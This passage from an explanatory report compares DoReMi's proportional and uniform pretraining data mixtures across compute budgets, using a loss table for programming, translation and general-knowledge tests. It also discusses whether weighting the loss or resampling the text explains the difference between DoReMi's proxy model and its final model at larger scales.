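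Comparing the same mixtures at several scales gives better evidence. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) tested two mixtures from DoReMi, labelled "proportional" and "uniform", at six compute budgets, the largest 50 times the smallest.

| Test | Loss at the smallest budget, proportional / uniform | Loss at the largest budget, proportional / uniform |
|---|---|---|
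| Python programming (MBPP) | 2.84 / 6.88 | 1.20 / 3.74 |
| Translation (Flores) | 4.16 / 7.77 | 2.54 / 6.02 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 1.68 / 1.90 | 1.51 / 1.77 |

With more computing power, both mixtures improved on every test. The gap between them narrowed from 4.0 to 2.5 on programming, but hardly changed on translation and grew slightly on general knowledge. The choice of weights therefore still mattered as computing power increased, at least within this range. These budgets cover the whole training run, so they don't separate the effect of a larger model from that of more training.

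The way a developer applies the weights may also matter more in larger models. DoReMi's proxy model multiplies the loss by the domain weights, while the final model samples text in proportion to them. At 280 million parameters, the proxy had a lower loss than an ordinary model of the same size in 19 of 22 domains. At one billion parameters, it had a lower loss in none, although a final model of that size trained with the proxy's averaged weights improved in 19. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying the loss works less well than resampling, which would be consistent with An and colleagues' findings on noisy training steps. But the comparison can't confirm this, because the proxy's weights also changed throughout training and the final model's did not. Training two models with the same fixed weights, one by multiplying the loss and the other by resampling text, would isolate the effect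 of the method.
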